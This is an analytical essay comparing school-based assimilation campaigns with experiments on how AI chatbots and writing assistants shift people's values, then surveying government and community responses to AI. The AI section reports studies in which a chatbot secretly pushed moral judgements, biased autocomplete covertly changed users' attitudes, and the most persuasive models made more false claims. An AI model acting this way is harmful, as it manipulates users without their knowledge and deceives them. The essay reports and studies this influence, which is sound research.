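| Annexed Lorraine, 1871 to the 1950s | Restrictions by two states | Unclear | Strict | Parties and newspapers | Votes, surveys | Stronger regional identity, no loss of loyalty to France |
| Franco's Spain, 1939–75 | Bans on Catalan and Basque | Jobs that needed Spanish | Strict | Strong, partly underground | Survival of the languages | No clean test |
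| Catalonia, from 1983 | Schooling in Catalan | Moderate | Compulsory | Weak among Spanish speakers | Stated identity | Disputed |
| Prussia, from 1872 | Schooling in German, state inspectors | Limited by official hostility | Strict but gradual | Church, banks, co-operatives | Votes, enrolment | Disputed |
| Turkey, from 1924 | Secular schooling | Low in poor districts | Strict | Weak once Islamic schools closed | Schooling, names | Backlash among devout families |
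| Indonesia, 1970s | New state schools | High | Islamic schools stayed open | Strong Islamic schools | Enrolment | Religious schooling grew |
| Headscarf law, France, 2004 | Ban in state schools | Nothing new | Strict | Weak | Schooling, stated identity | More religious, and more French |

### Attainable goals

Fouka concludes that schools build a nation more successfully when the goal is attainable, when education and the majority's identity bring high returns, and when the state enforces its rules strictly. She applies these conditions to particular campaigns in a chapter of *La fabrique d'une nation* (Rohner and Zhuravskaya, 2024), a collection on nation-building.

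Turkey's experience suggests that a campaign's goals matter. Sakalli found that after the schools became secular, devout parents gave their children more religious names, and results at school got worse. In the 1970s, the state expanded Islamic schools, which demanded less of religious families. More of these families enrolled their daughters, and women ended up with more education and better jobs.

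However, the condition does not hold if "attainable" means culturally close. German-Americans were already culturally close to other Americans, and Fouka chose them partly because assimilation should have worked on them. Indigenous children were the most culturally distant, yet the boarding schools changed them on most measures. What people must give up seems to matter more than how different they are at the start. Conscripts in Spain and graduates in Nigeria gained a national loyalty without having to give up a regional one, and neither programme seems to have provoked a backlash.

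Opinions may also be easier to change than identities. From 2004 China introduced new politics textbooks province by province. In 2013 Davide Cantoni, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who had used either the old books or the new ones. As they report in Rohner and Zhuravskaya's book, students with the new books trusted officials more and free markets less, as the government wanted, but did not clearly feel more Chinese. The new books were also meant to increase support for protecting the environment. If anything, that support fell, perhaps because students thought environmental protection would slow economic growth.

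### Rewards, and who pays them

The high rewards for learning French help explain why the campaign in France worked. Parents filled the schools once those rewards appeared, so the effect of popular demand is hard to separate from the effect of the rewards. The bans on German, by contrast, made school more unpleasant for German-Americans and gave them no new reason to learn English.

But rewards are neither necessary nor sufficient for a campaign to work. Native American men who attended off-reservation schools assimilated without earning more. In Indonesia, state schools gave children skills and ambitions, but many of those children then went on to Islamic secondary schools.

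In *Choosing Ethnicity*, Jia and Persson (2021) found that a reward can change even the ethnicity that parents choose for a child. Some Chinese provinces give minorities material benefits. By custom, the child of a mixed marriage takes the father's ethnicity, but the benefits made families with a minority mother more likely to choose hers instead. The effect was larger where more such families still followed the custom, perhaps because where many had already switched, only those who cared most about the father's line remained.

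An official label may be a poor guide to how a child grows up, and these benefits drew families towards the minority rather than away from it. Still, the finding means that the same payment can have a large effect in one town and a small one in the next, depending on what the neighbours do.

Governments can promise a reward for assimilating that the majority then withholds. Rohner and Zhuravskaya cite Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman's argument that visible physical differences make a minority easier to exclude, and suggest this is why a national school system has not ended discrimination in France against people whose families came from former French colonies. These people can speak perfect French and still be rejected. The rejection-identification model predicts that people in this situation will return to their group.

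Governments may win more loyalty by giving people money without requiring cultural change. Rohner and Zhuravskaya's slides on the book cite a study by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth of the New Deal, the US relief and spending programme of the 1930s. In places that received more support, people later bought more war bonds and volunteered more for the Army. German-Americans under the language ban, by contrast, volunteered less.

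### Enforcement now and resentment later

To make the case for strict enforcement, Fouka contrasts French teachers, who shamed and hit pupils for speaking the local language, with American officials, who let parents turn to private schools. France fits this argument less well than it seems to. Most adults at the time of the language atlas had left school before attendance became compulsory, so they had strict teachers but were not required to attend.

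The evidence from Prussia supports her better. Once the government began sending its own school inspectors, enrolment rose mainly where Catholics and Protestants lived together. According to the chapter on Prussia in Rohner and Zhuravskaya's book, enrolment did not change in the mostly Catholic counties of the west, and a larger share of pupils went to private schools, which the state had left open as an alternative.

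In the model of cultural transmission, cutting off parents' ways of resisting can work for a while and then fail. In the earlier example, cutting $m$ from 0.3 to 0.1 backfired among the most attached families, for whom $v=A/c$ was 0.9. But a government can also raise the cost $c$ by fining parents or raiding secret classes. If this pushes $v$ below about 0.79, the same cut in $m$ no longer backfires.

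Suppose enforcement doubles $c$ for one generation, and its injustice permanently raises $A$ by a tenth. The government then gives up, and $c$ and $m$ return to normal.

| Generation | $v$ | $m$ | Children of attached families who keep the culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 0.90 | 0.3 | 74.1% |
| During it | 0.495 | 0.1 | 50.1% |
| After it | 0.99 | 0.3 | 78.5% |

With the campaign, about 39% of the original group's descendants would still have the culture after the two later generations, compared with 55% if the government had done nothing. But the last generation of families would be more determined, and would pass on their culture more successfully than families did before the campaign. A researcher who studied only those families would report a backlash and miss that the campaign had shrunk the minority.

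The numbers are invented, and the result depends on whether mistreatment raises $A$. The survey of Crimean Tatars suggests it can, while the study of Mexican-origin adolescents suggests it often doesn't.

### Churches, schools and the size of the group

Several of the groups that resisted had institutions the state did not control. Lorrainers had newspapers, and Indonesian Muslims had self-financing schools. Poles in Prussia founded banks, clubs and co-operatives, and taught Polish culture in confirmation classes. Such institutions also helped limit secular reform in Belgium. France made its state schools secular in the 1880s, but similar plans in Belgium set off two "school wars", in 1879–84 and 1950–59, which ended in a compromise that left Catholic and state schools side by side.

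Backlash can occur without organisation, though. In Tornedalen the pupils reacted while their neighbours were assimilating. German-American Sunday schools grew after the bans, but Fouka found no sign that the Lutheran church itself had responded. The church may have mattered mainly because it gave parents somewhere to send their children.

The evidence on group size is mixed. German-Americans reacted more strongly where there were fewer of them, but the people of annexed Lorraine also reacted, even though they were a majority in their own towns. A small group has more reason to fear disappearing, but a large one can more easily support a newspaper or a political party.

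Rohner and Zhuravskaya, in their survey of the economics of nation-building, look at the mix of groups in the whole country instead of the size of one minority. They review curricula, propaganda, contact between groups, decentralisation and foreign intervention, with examples of policies that worked and policies that backfired. Much depends, in their view, on polarisation and segregation. Their slides define polarisation as

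$$\sum_i \pi_i^2(1-\pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is each group's share of the population. Two equal groups score 0.25, the maximum. Ten equal groups score only 0.09, the same as a country split 90 to 10. Segregation is the extent to which the groups live in different regions.

In polarised countries where groups live side by side, they recommend schools and shared experiences that make group differences less noticeable. In segregated countries they recommend federalism, because they think a democracy can hardly assimilate a minority that has a region to itself. France assimilated its regional minorities although its regions were once about as segregated as Spain's, but it began doing so under a monarchy in which very few people could vote. The advice is plausible, but it rests on broad comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways.

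### War and severity

War or foreign rule accompanied some of the strongest backlashes. The bans on German followed a war with Germany, and Lorraine also changed hands after a war. Rohner and Zhuravskaya conclude that a foreign power cannot build a nation from outside, and point out that Russia's invasion united a long-divided Ukraine. But much of their evidence concerns bombing, military aid and annexation, so it may show how people respond to an attack more than to another culture. In Tornedalen, Turkey and Indonesia, where governments acted in peacetime, the reactions were small or came from only part of the population.

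Rohner and Zhuravskaya's further claim that discriminatory repression of minority cultures usually backfires is more general than the table supports. The boarding schools were the most severe campaign in the table, and they assimilated their pupils. The bans on German were harsh enough to offend people but too weak to stop them from opening a Sunday school. Harshness seems most likely to backfire in that middle range, where parents feel threatened and can still resist.

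### How far can the sample be trusted?

Backlash looks almost as common as success among the seven education campaigns that Rohner and Zhuravskaya classify in their slides. Four attained their goals (France, the United States during mass immigration, Catalonia and China), and three backfired on minorities (Prussia, the United States after the First World War and Indonesia).

But several of these verdicts are doubtful. The Chinese textbooks changed political opinions without clearly changing national identity, and newer surveys contradict the result in Catalonia. Rohner and Zhuravskaya's introduction groups Prussia's Germanisation policy with the French schools as a reform that made the country more homogeneous, while the slides say that it backfired among the Poles. The share of pupils who spoke Polish did rise in the province of Posen, but Ruth Maria Schüler and Francesco Cinnirella can't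 tell whether Poles held on to their language or Germans moved away. Germany later lost most of its Polish-speaking areas, so its homogeneity today is poor evidence that Bismarck's schools worked.

The cases are also not a random sample, because a law that achieves the opposite of its purpose makes a more interesting article than one that works roughly as intended. Suppose that out of 100 campaigns, 60 succeed, 30 have no effect and 10 backfire. If researchers publish on six in ten of the backfires but only one in ten of the others, readers will see six successes, three null results and six backlashes. Backlash will seem to happen 40% of the time instead of 10%. I know of no measurement of this bias for assimilation campaigns, so its size is a guess.

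Completely successful campaigns are also easy to overlook. If a people lost its language and name three centuries ago, nobody today forms a party, seeks an apology or answers a survey as one of its members. But famous successes may attract researchers, as France has, which could bias the evidence toward success.

The choice of outcome also distorts the comparison. The French success is clearest for language, while many of the backlashes appear in names, marriages and votes. If researchers had measured the same outcomes everywhere, they might have classified some successes as backlashes, or the reverse.

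Few assimilation campaigns seem to have left a whole minority less assimilated than it would otherwise have been. Lorraine is the strongest candidate, though the wars may have caused much of the backlash there. Backlash among the families most attached to their culture is common enough that any government planning such a campaign should expect some.

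## Do people resist when an AI shifts their values?

In experiments on AI influence, participants often object to being persuaded by a machine, but on average they still move towards the AI's position. Researchers have tested both accidental and deliberate influence. Most of these experiments last a few minutes, whereas studies of state campaigns follow families for decades.

### Influence that nobody intends

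Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word, which favours common phrasing over rare phrasing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that this makes writing more alike. AI-written college application essays vary less than students' own and most resemble those of affluent applicants. Writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers have also become more uniform, though this could have other causes.

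The opinions that models express are narrow too, and by default tend to reflect the assumptions of Western, educated and well-off people. When asked to answer as a member of another group, a model often gives that group's average opinion or an outsider's stereotype. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models from American and Chinese companies 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit and made them choose between two options. All three consistently chose options that favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

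Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out mathematically what happens when many people write with the same AI. Let $r_i$ be the style that writer $i$ prefers, $q$ the AI's style, and $\lambda$ the strength of the pressure to write as the AI does. Each writer eventually settles at

$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,q$$

The gap between two writers under the same pressure therefore shrinks to $1-\lambda$ of what it would have been. Suppose one writer would use a regional expression in 60% of the places where it fits and another in 20%, while the AI uses it in 10%. With $\lambda=0.5$ they end up at 35% and 15%, and the gap falls from 40 points to 20. If the company keeps retraining the AI on both writers' output, the AI's usage rises to 40% and the writers settle at 50% and 30%. Retraining moves the shared norm towards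 the writers but leaves the gap at 20 points.

An AI that adapts to each writer can preserve more of the difference. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that people may conform more than is good for everyone, because each writer gains from sounding clear and standard but ignores what others lose when distinctive voices disappear. The paper has no data on real writers. Like the model of Tomašev and colleagues, its model excludes backlash by assumption, because $\lambda$ can't be negative and so nobody can start using more dialect out of irritation with the AI.

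### A shift in values without convergence

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (*Deflecting the Value Compass*, 2026) tested whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changes what people value. They had 200 American adults advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire that weighs personal values, such as achievement and independence, against social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

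Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think but never to recommend an action or argue for a value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

On a six-point scale, people who had a conversation moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than those who only read. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about the same as the shifts in earlier experiments that deliberately targeted particular values. Most of the change came from people rating success and influence as more important, while they cared about others roughly as much as before. By the third dilemma, which they handled without AI, the difference between the groups had disappeared.

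Participants did not detectably converge, even though all three chatbots moved them in the same direction. If everyone's score rises by 0.4, the gaps between people stay the same. Participants' written advice borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, but those conversations differed, so the advice did not become more alike overall. Rahman and colleagues did find one change by the third dilemma, when people who had talked to a chatbot differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though not in which values they put first.

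The participants had little reason to resist because they thought the study was about giving advice and assessing AI. They liked the chatbots, but how much they liked them did not predict whose values shifted.

The study doesn't establish exactly what caused the shift. A conversation took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. All the participants were American, so the study didn't test whether Americans and, for example, Indonesians would become more alike after talking to the same chatbot, which matters more for cultural convergence. If both groups moved equally far towards personal values, the distance between the two cultures would not change. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small convergence among the Americans.

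### Chatbots and writing assistants with an agenda

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting an underperforming relative and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations the chatbot secretly tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, while in the other four it talked about something harmless, such as cats and dogs.

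Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, harsh judgements fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, then to 6.8 by the follow-up. Among the 26 people who had made any lenient judgements, these rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The chatbot pushed everyone towards the middle of the scale, so this was a small-scale case of engineered convergence. If the midpoint is the target $G$, the strength of influence $\alpha$, which would be negative in a backlash, was about 0.2 for harsh judgements and 0.7 for lenient ones.

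The evidence for the immediate change is stronger than the evidence that it lasted. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has influenced them. Teng and colleagues checked for this using ratings of acts the chatbot had not discussed, which did not change immediately. But two weeks later the harsh ratings of those acts had fallen too, which narrowed the difference between judgements the chatbot had tried to change and those it had not. The harmless conversations are also a weak comparison, because discussing an act with anyone for five minutes might change how a person judges it.

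Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the influence, but they infer this from participants finding both kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. The changes were also limited, since participants who came to see an act as less immoral still wanted about the same punishment for it.

Writing assistants can change people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

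A follow-up paper, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. The researchers warned some participants beforehand and others afterwards, but co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

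The suggestions also shifted people's views more than similar arguments in a fixed text did. This may be because a suggestion appears while people are still working out what to say, so it can feel like part of their own thinking.

Open persuasion by chatbots also works. The largest test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations changed opinions more than a written message did, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Extra training in persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

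If AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, a campaign to engineer convergence wouldn't need a detailed profile of every person or culture. But the participants in the tailoring study all lived in one country and shared many assumptions, so the result doesn't show that one set of arguments would work equally well across cultures.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential election moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved the other side's voters by about 10 points. The smaller American effects suggest that people hold on to their choice more firmly when they have already heard most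 of the arguments. But even in the US, the average voter did not move away from the candidate the chatbot supported.

### Objections to the messenger

These experiments measure what people think after a conversation, but not whether they consider such conversations acceptable. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the opposite side of that issue that wanted to talk to them. The campaign would either inform them or try to change their mind, using either a human or a chatbot.

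The table gives the average effect of each feature on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | No clear change | −0.23 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Feeling of a threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
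| Expected benefit | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch distinguish a persuasion penalty from an AI penalty. People seem to object to persuasion mainly because it threatens their freedom, which fits reactance theory. Their objection to a campaign's use of a chatbot stems more from the belief that campaigns should not operate that way. The AI penalty was larger among people who already considered AI risky.

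Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no sign that the penalties for persuasion and for using a machine amplify each other, though they had expected this. In the United States the two penalties added up, while in Britain they partly offset each other on four of the six outcomes. The British estimates imply that persuasion by a human worsened people's view of the organisation by 0.55 points, information from a chatbot by 0.63, and persuasion by a chatbot by 0.88, which is less than the 1.18 that the first two add up to. This may be because people who already dislike a campaign for one reason have less goodwill left to lose.

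The chatbot did not make people less willing to take part, perhaps because few wanted to talk to the other side anyway. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded somewhat more favourably to a chatbot. An organisation that counted only participants could therefore miss the damage to its reputation.

These results don't show a backlash. Participants judged a description and never talked to the chatbot, and nobody measured whether they held their opinion more strongly afterwards. The campaign also always opposed their view on an issue they cared about, so they might object less to an AI that agreed with them.

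Tone also affects resistance. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine a choice, such as ordering a burger and fries, and then showed them a chatbot's advice against it. Blunt orders caused more reactance than polite suggestions and made people less inclined to follow the advice, but participants found the polite chatbot dull. An AI could presumably reduce resistance by being polite to everyone, whereas French schoolmasters punished children for speaking their own language.

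### When the AI belongs to the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether suspicion makes people harder for an AI to persuade. Each of their 2,144 American participants believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change each participant's mind in a short conversation.

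Beforehand, some Democrats read that ChatGPT's training data leaned right, and some Republicans read that it leaned left. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the opposing party. Another group read only that AI in general can be biased, and a control group read nothing.

| What participants read | Change in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
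|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | −0.93 |
| The same, with details about Altman | −0.86 |

After the strongest message, people corrected their beliefs 28% less, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%, and the share who abandoned their belief entirely fell from 34% to 22%. The general warning about bias made no detectable difference.

Participants who read the strongest message also wrote more and argued more, which suggests they were actively resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it. They still ended up closer to its position than they had been. The resistance was not clearly stronger among committed partisans, which is surprising if it came from defending a political identity.

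The 28% may be too low. Everyone in the study had a conversation, so we can't tell how much their answers would have changed without one. DiGiuseppe and Robison also chose people who had just agreed with a mistaken statement, and some of them would probably have agreed less the second time anyway. If that accounted for 0.3 points of the fall in agreement, the message would have cut real persuasion by 38%.

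The study also could not detect whether views hardened among the people most likely to react that way, because the scale had no stronger answer for someone who already agreed "a great deal".

### Do corrections backfire?

For years many people believed that arguing against someone's opinion tends to strengthen it. Much of the support for this belief came from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students a mock news report in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added that investigators had found none. Among conservatives, this correction raised the share who believed Iraq had had the weapons from about a third to nearly two thirds.

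The result was striking but not robust. Each round of the study had fewer than 200 participants, only some of whom were conservatives. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq test with slightly different materials, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, although a correction about Bush's tax cuts did backfire.

Larger studies then failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and no correction made people more wrong on average. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for backlash in opinions as well as factual beliefs. They gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and both supporters and opponents moved towards the position the evidence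 favoured.

Nyhan himself later accepted that backfire effects are rare. In *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he argued that false beliefs survive mainly because the effects of corrections fade and politicians keep repeating the claims. The original finding was probably either a chance result in a small group or a reaction too specific to its time and wording to generalize.

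Distrust of a chatbot can weaken its persuasion without causing a backlash, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose people would rate their agreement with a false claim at 3.0 if nobody argued with them. A chatbot they consider neutral lowers this to 1.8, and one they consider hostile lowers it to 2.1. A headline could truthfully say that partisan suspicion makes people cling to false beliefs, even though both chatbots persuaded them. Only a rating above 3.0 would be a backlash. DiGiuseppe and Robison found weaker persuasion, not a backlash.

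People can accept a fact and keep their loyalties, so the failure to find backfire doesn't settle the question about identity. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected false statements by Trump. His supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs but liked him as much as before. A Breton who learned that most employers wanted French speakers could likewise accept this without feeling any less Breton.

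### Visible influence and lasting identities

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to stop it from persuading them. Lin and colleagues told their participants this, and the chatbots still persuaded them. General warnings about bias also failed to protect people from the influence of the writing assistants and ChatGPT. But persuasion weakened when people learned that the AI favoured their opponents. This suggests that resistance to engineered convergence depends more on whether people know whose values an AI promotes than on whether they know it is an AI. Someone who thinks her assistant serves a hostile government or a rival culture has a reason to resist it.

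Visibility may also affect whether people return to an AI. After the strongest message about partisan bias, participants were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again and trusted chatbots slightly less. Researchers pay people to finish a conversation, but at home a user can close the app or switch to another assistant. Outside the laboratory, people may therefore resist mostly by avoiding the AI. A study that measures opinions after a compulsory conversation can't detect this.

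Influence that people don't notice can't provoke reactance, but parents might still respond once they saw their children losing the culture. These experiments couldn't detect that response because they gave parents no such loss to notice. Participants rated moral dilemmas, policies or candidates, usually within minutes, whereas the German-American backlash took years to appear. The researchers also didn't measure how strongly participants felt Tatar, Catalan or Muslim.

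The experiments also leave out most of what people react to in a real campaign. Participants didn't lose a school or a language, and they had no congregation or newspaper to organise them. Someone who changes her mind about the minimum wage in a ten-minute chat gives up very little, so her agreement is poor evidence that she would accept a change in what her children learn about who they are.

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018) suggests that longer exposure to the other side can produce a different result. Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month that reposted messages from opposing politicians and commentators. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, which is a true backlash, while Democrats showed no clear change. The account only reposted messages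 from human partisans, so Republicans may have been reacting to those people rather than to automation. The study also concerned political identity, which people can change more easily than a mother tongue or a religion.

A direct test would have to last much longer. Researchers could give some villages an assistant that favours the national language and culture, give similar villages one that favours their own, and track for several years what parents teach their children. They would need to record which families stopped using the assistant as well as what the remaining users believed, since those most attached to their culture might be the first to stop.

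## How have governments and communities reacted to the values in AI systems?

Participants in these experiments dealt with an AI individually. Since 2023, governments and communities have responded to AI systems by refusing to buy them, controlling their output, and building alternatives.

Most public hostility to AI has little to do with its values. A town might vote against a data centre because of electricity bills, and a union might oppose AI because it fears for its members' jobs. The polls of late 2026 mostly asked whether AI is developing too fast or could threaten human survival, and a devout Muslim and a committed atheist could both say yes. People who want more control over AI might also be quicker to object to its values, but these polls don't show that they object now.

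### The American order against "woke AI"

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black Vikings and a female pope when users asked for historical pictures, and after an outcry Google stopped it from drawing people for several months. President Trump cited pictures like these in his executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. He directed federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI".

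Trump's order demands neutrality but takes a side by listing systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of the ideology it opposes, though many Americans believe both are real. Its requirements for companies are milder than its language. Developers may build partisan judgements into a model as long as users can easily find out about them, and can comply by disclosing the model's standing instructions or test results. Trump also wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold on the private market.

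Officials then softened the order further. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order, repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also request the results of tests for political bias, or details of any changes the developer made to satisfy another government. The guidance expires after two years unless the Office extends it. Hickok (2026) objected that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

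The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, started with a tougher version. Its March 2026 draft named DEI as a forbidden dogma and let the government test models against undisclosed benchmarks, according to *GSA's New AI Clause* by the law firm Baker Botts. State laws increasingly require companies to test their models for bias against demographic groups, and the firm warned that federal officials might treat this testing as ideological.

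*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of a revised draft of the GSA's AI clause. Some of their objections, such as those to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, concerned business more than values. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final clause dropped most of the language about ideology. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time.

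Other departments followed the order more closely. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them contract templates they could adapt (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

None of these documents shows that any model now answers differently. If developers do change their models, the changes could affect many users outside the US government, because a company that sells one model worldwide may not want to maintain a separate version for civil servants. A user in Jakarta, for example, might get a model that was adjusted because of a dispute among Americans.

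Elon Musk launched the chatbot Grok in 2023 and promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI. When users complained that Grok's answers sounded much like those of its competitors, Musk blamed the internet text it was trained on. Companies that want their models to have different values may therefore still produce similar ones, because they train them on much of the same text.

### Chinese rules on what AI may tell people

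China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers of generative AI services to the public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a set of twelve official principles that includes patriotism, harmony and equality. Their models may not produce content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

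In 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical standard that made these duties measurable. Providers must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. The developer therefore has to train it to discuss these subjects in an approved way.

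The government has since extended its control to chatbots that imitate people. New rules for these services, including limits on content, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures*.

The 2023 measures partly defend against foreign values, but they also protect the Communist Party from criticism by Chinese citizens. Their stated aims are to promote the healthy development of AI and to protect national security, the public interest and people's rights. They also require developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity or faith, which gives minorities some protection on paper.

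China's control of its media can influence models built elsewhere too, because developers train them on Chinese text. Commercial chatbots, including some American ones, tend to describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### National and regional models

Other governments have paid for models that suit their own languages and norms. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, released SEA-LION in 2023 because existing models had been trained on so little text in Southeast Asian languages. By its count, these languages made up 13% of SEA-LION's training data, compared with 0.5% for Llama 2, from the American company Meta.

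Swiss universities released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40% of the data was not in English. They also wrote a charter, based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus, to guide its answers on controversial subjects. Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, a joint project of institutions across Latin America that want a model with better knowledge of the region. Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and advertised the chatbot's grasp of Islamic culture and values.

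Governments seldom build national AI models for cultural reasons alone. A government worried that an American company might cut off its service would want a national model even if it liked American values, and it may also hope for jobs and research. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that countries would need to build such models, has argued that every country should own the AI that encodes its culture and history.

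Local models can also depend on foreign ones. AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch, but built later versions of SEA-LION on models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. Further training can make such a model good at Thai or Indonesian while leaving many of the original developer's assumptions in place. Even a model with Swiss or Singaporean values protects a culture only if people choose it over ChatGPT.

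### Popes and Māori broadcasters

The Catholic Church has objected to AI's effect on culture more directly than most governments. In a speech to G7 leaders in June 2024, Pope Francis argued that generative AI repeats what it finds most often rather than really generating anything, and so risks "strengthening a dominant culture's advantage". His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

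The Church holds that its account of human dignity is true for everyone and promotes it worldwide, so neither pope was defending one local culture against all shared values. Catholics have also built AI to spread the Church's teaching. In 2023, a Catholic technology company launched Magisterium AI, a chatbot that uses Church documents to answer questions. A religious community may therefore resist the values in commercial AI and still welcome the technology.

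Some Indigenous groups have responded similarly. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe its archive of elders speaking Māori. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to train its own speech recognition software, and wrote a licence that restricts others to uses that benefit Māori. It also turned down companies that wanted to buy the data.

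In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio, including 1,381 hours of Māori. Te Hiku's engineers called this another case of colonisation and asked who had given permission. Their complaint was more about ownership than about opinions in the software, but they saw control of the language as part of keeping the culture. New Zealand's schools had once punished their grandparents for speaking Māori, and now a foreign company could sell them products built on the language.

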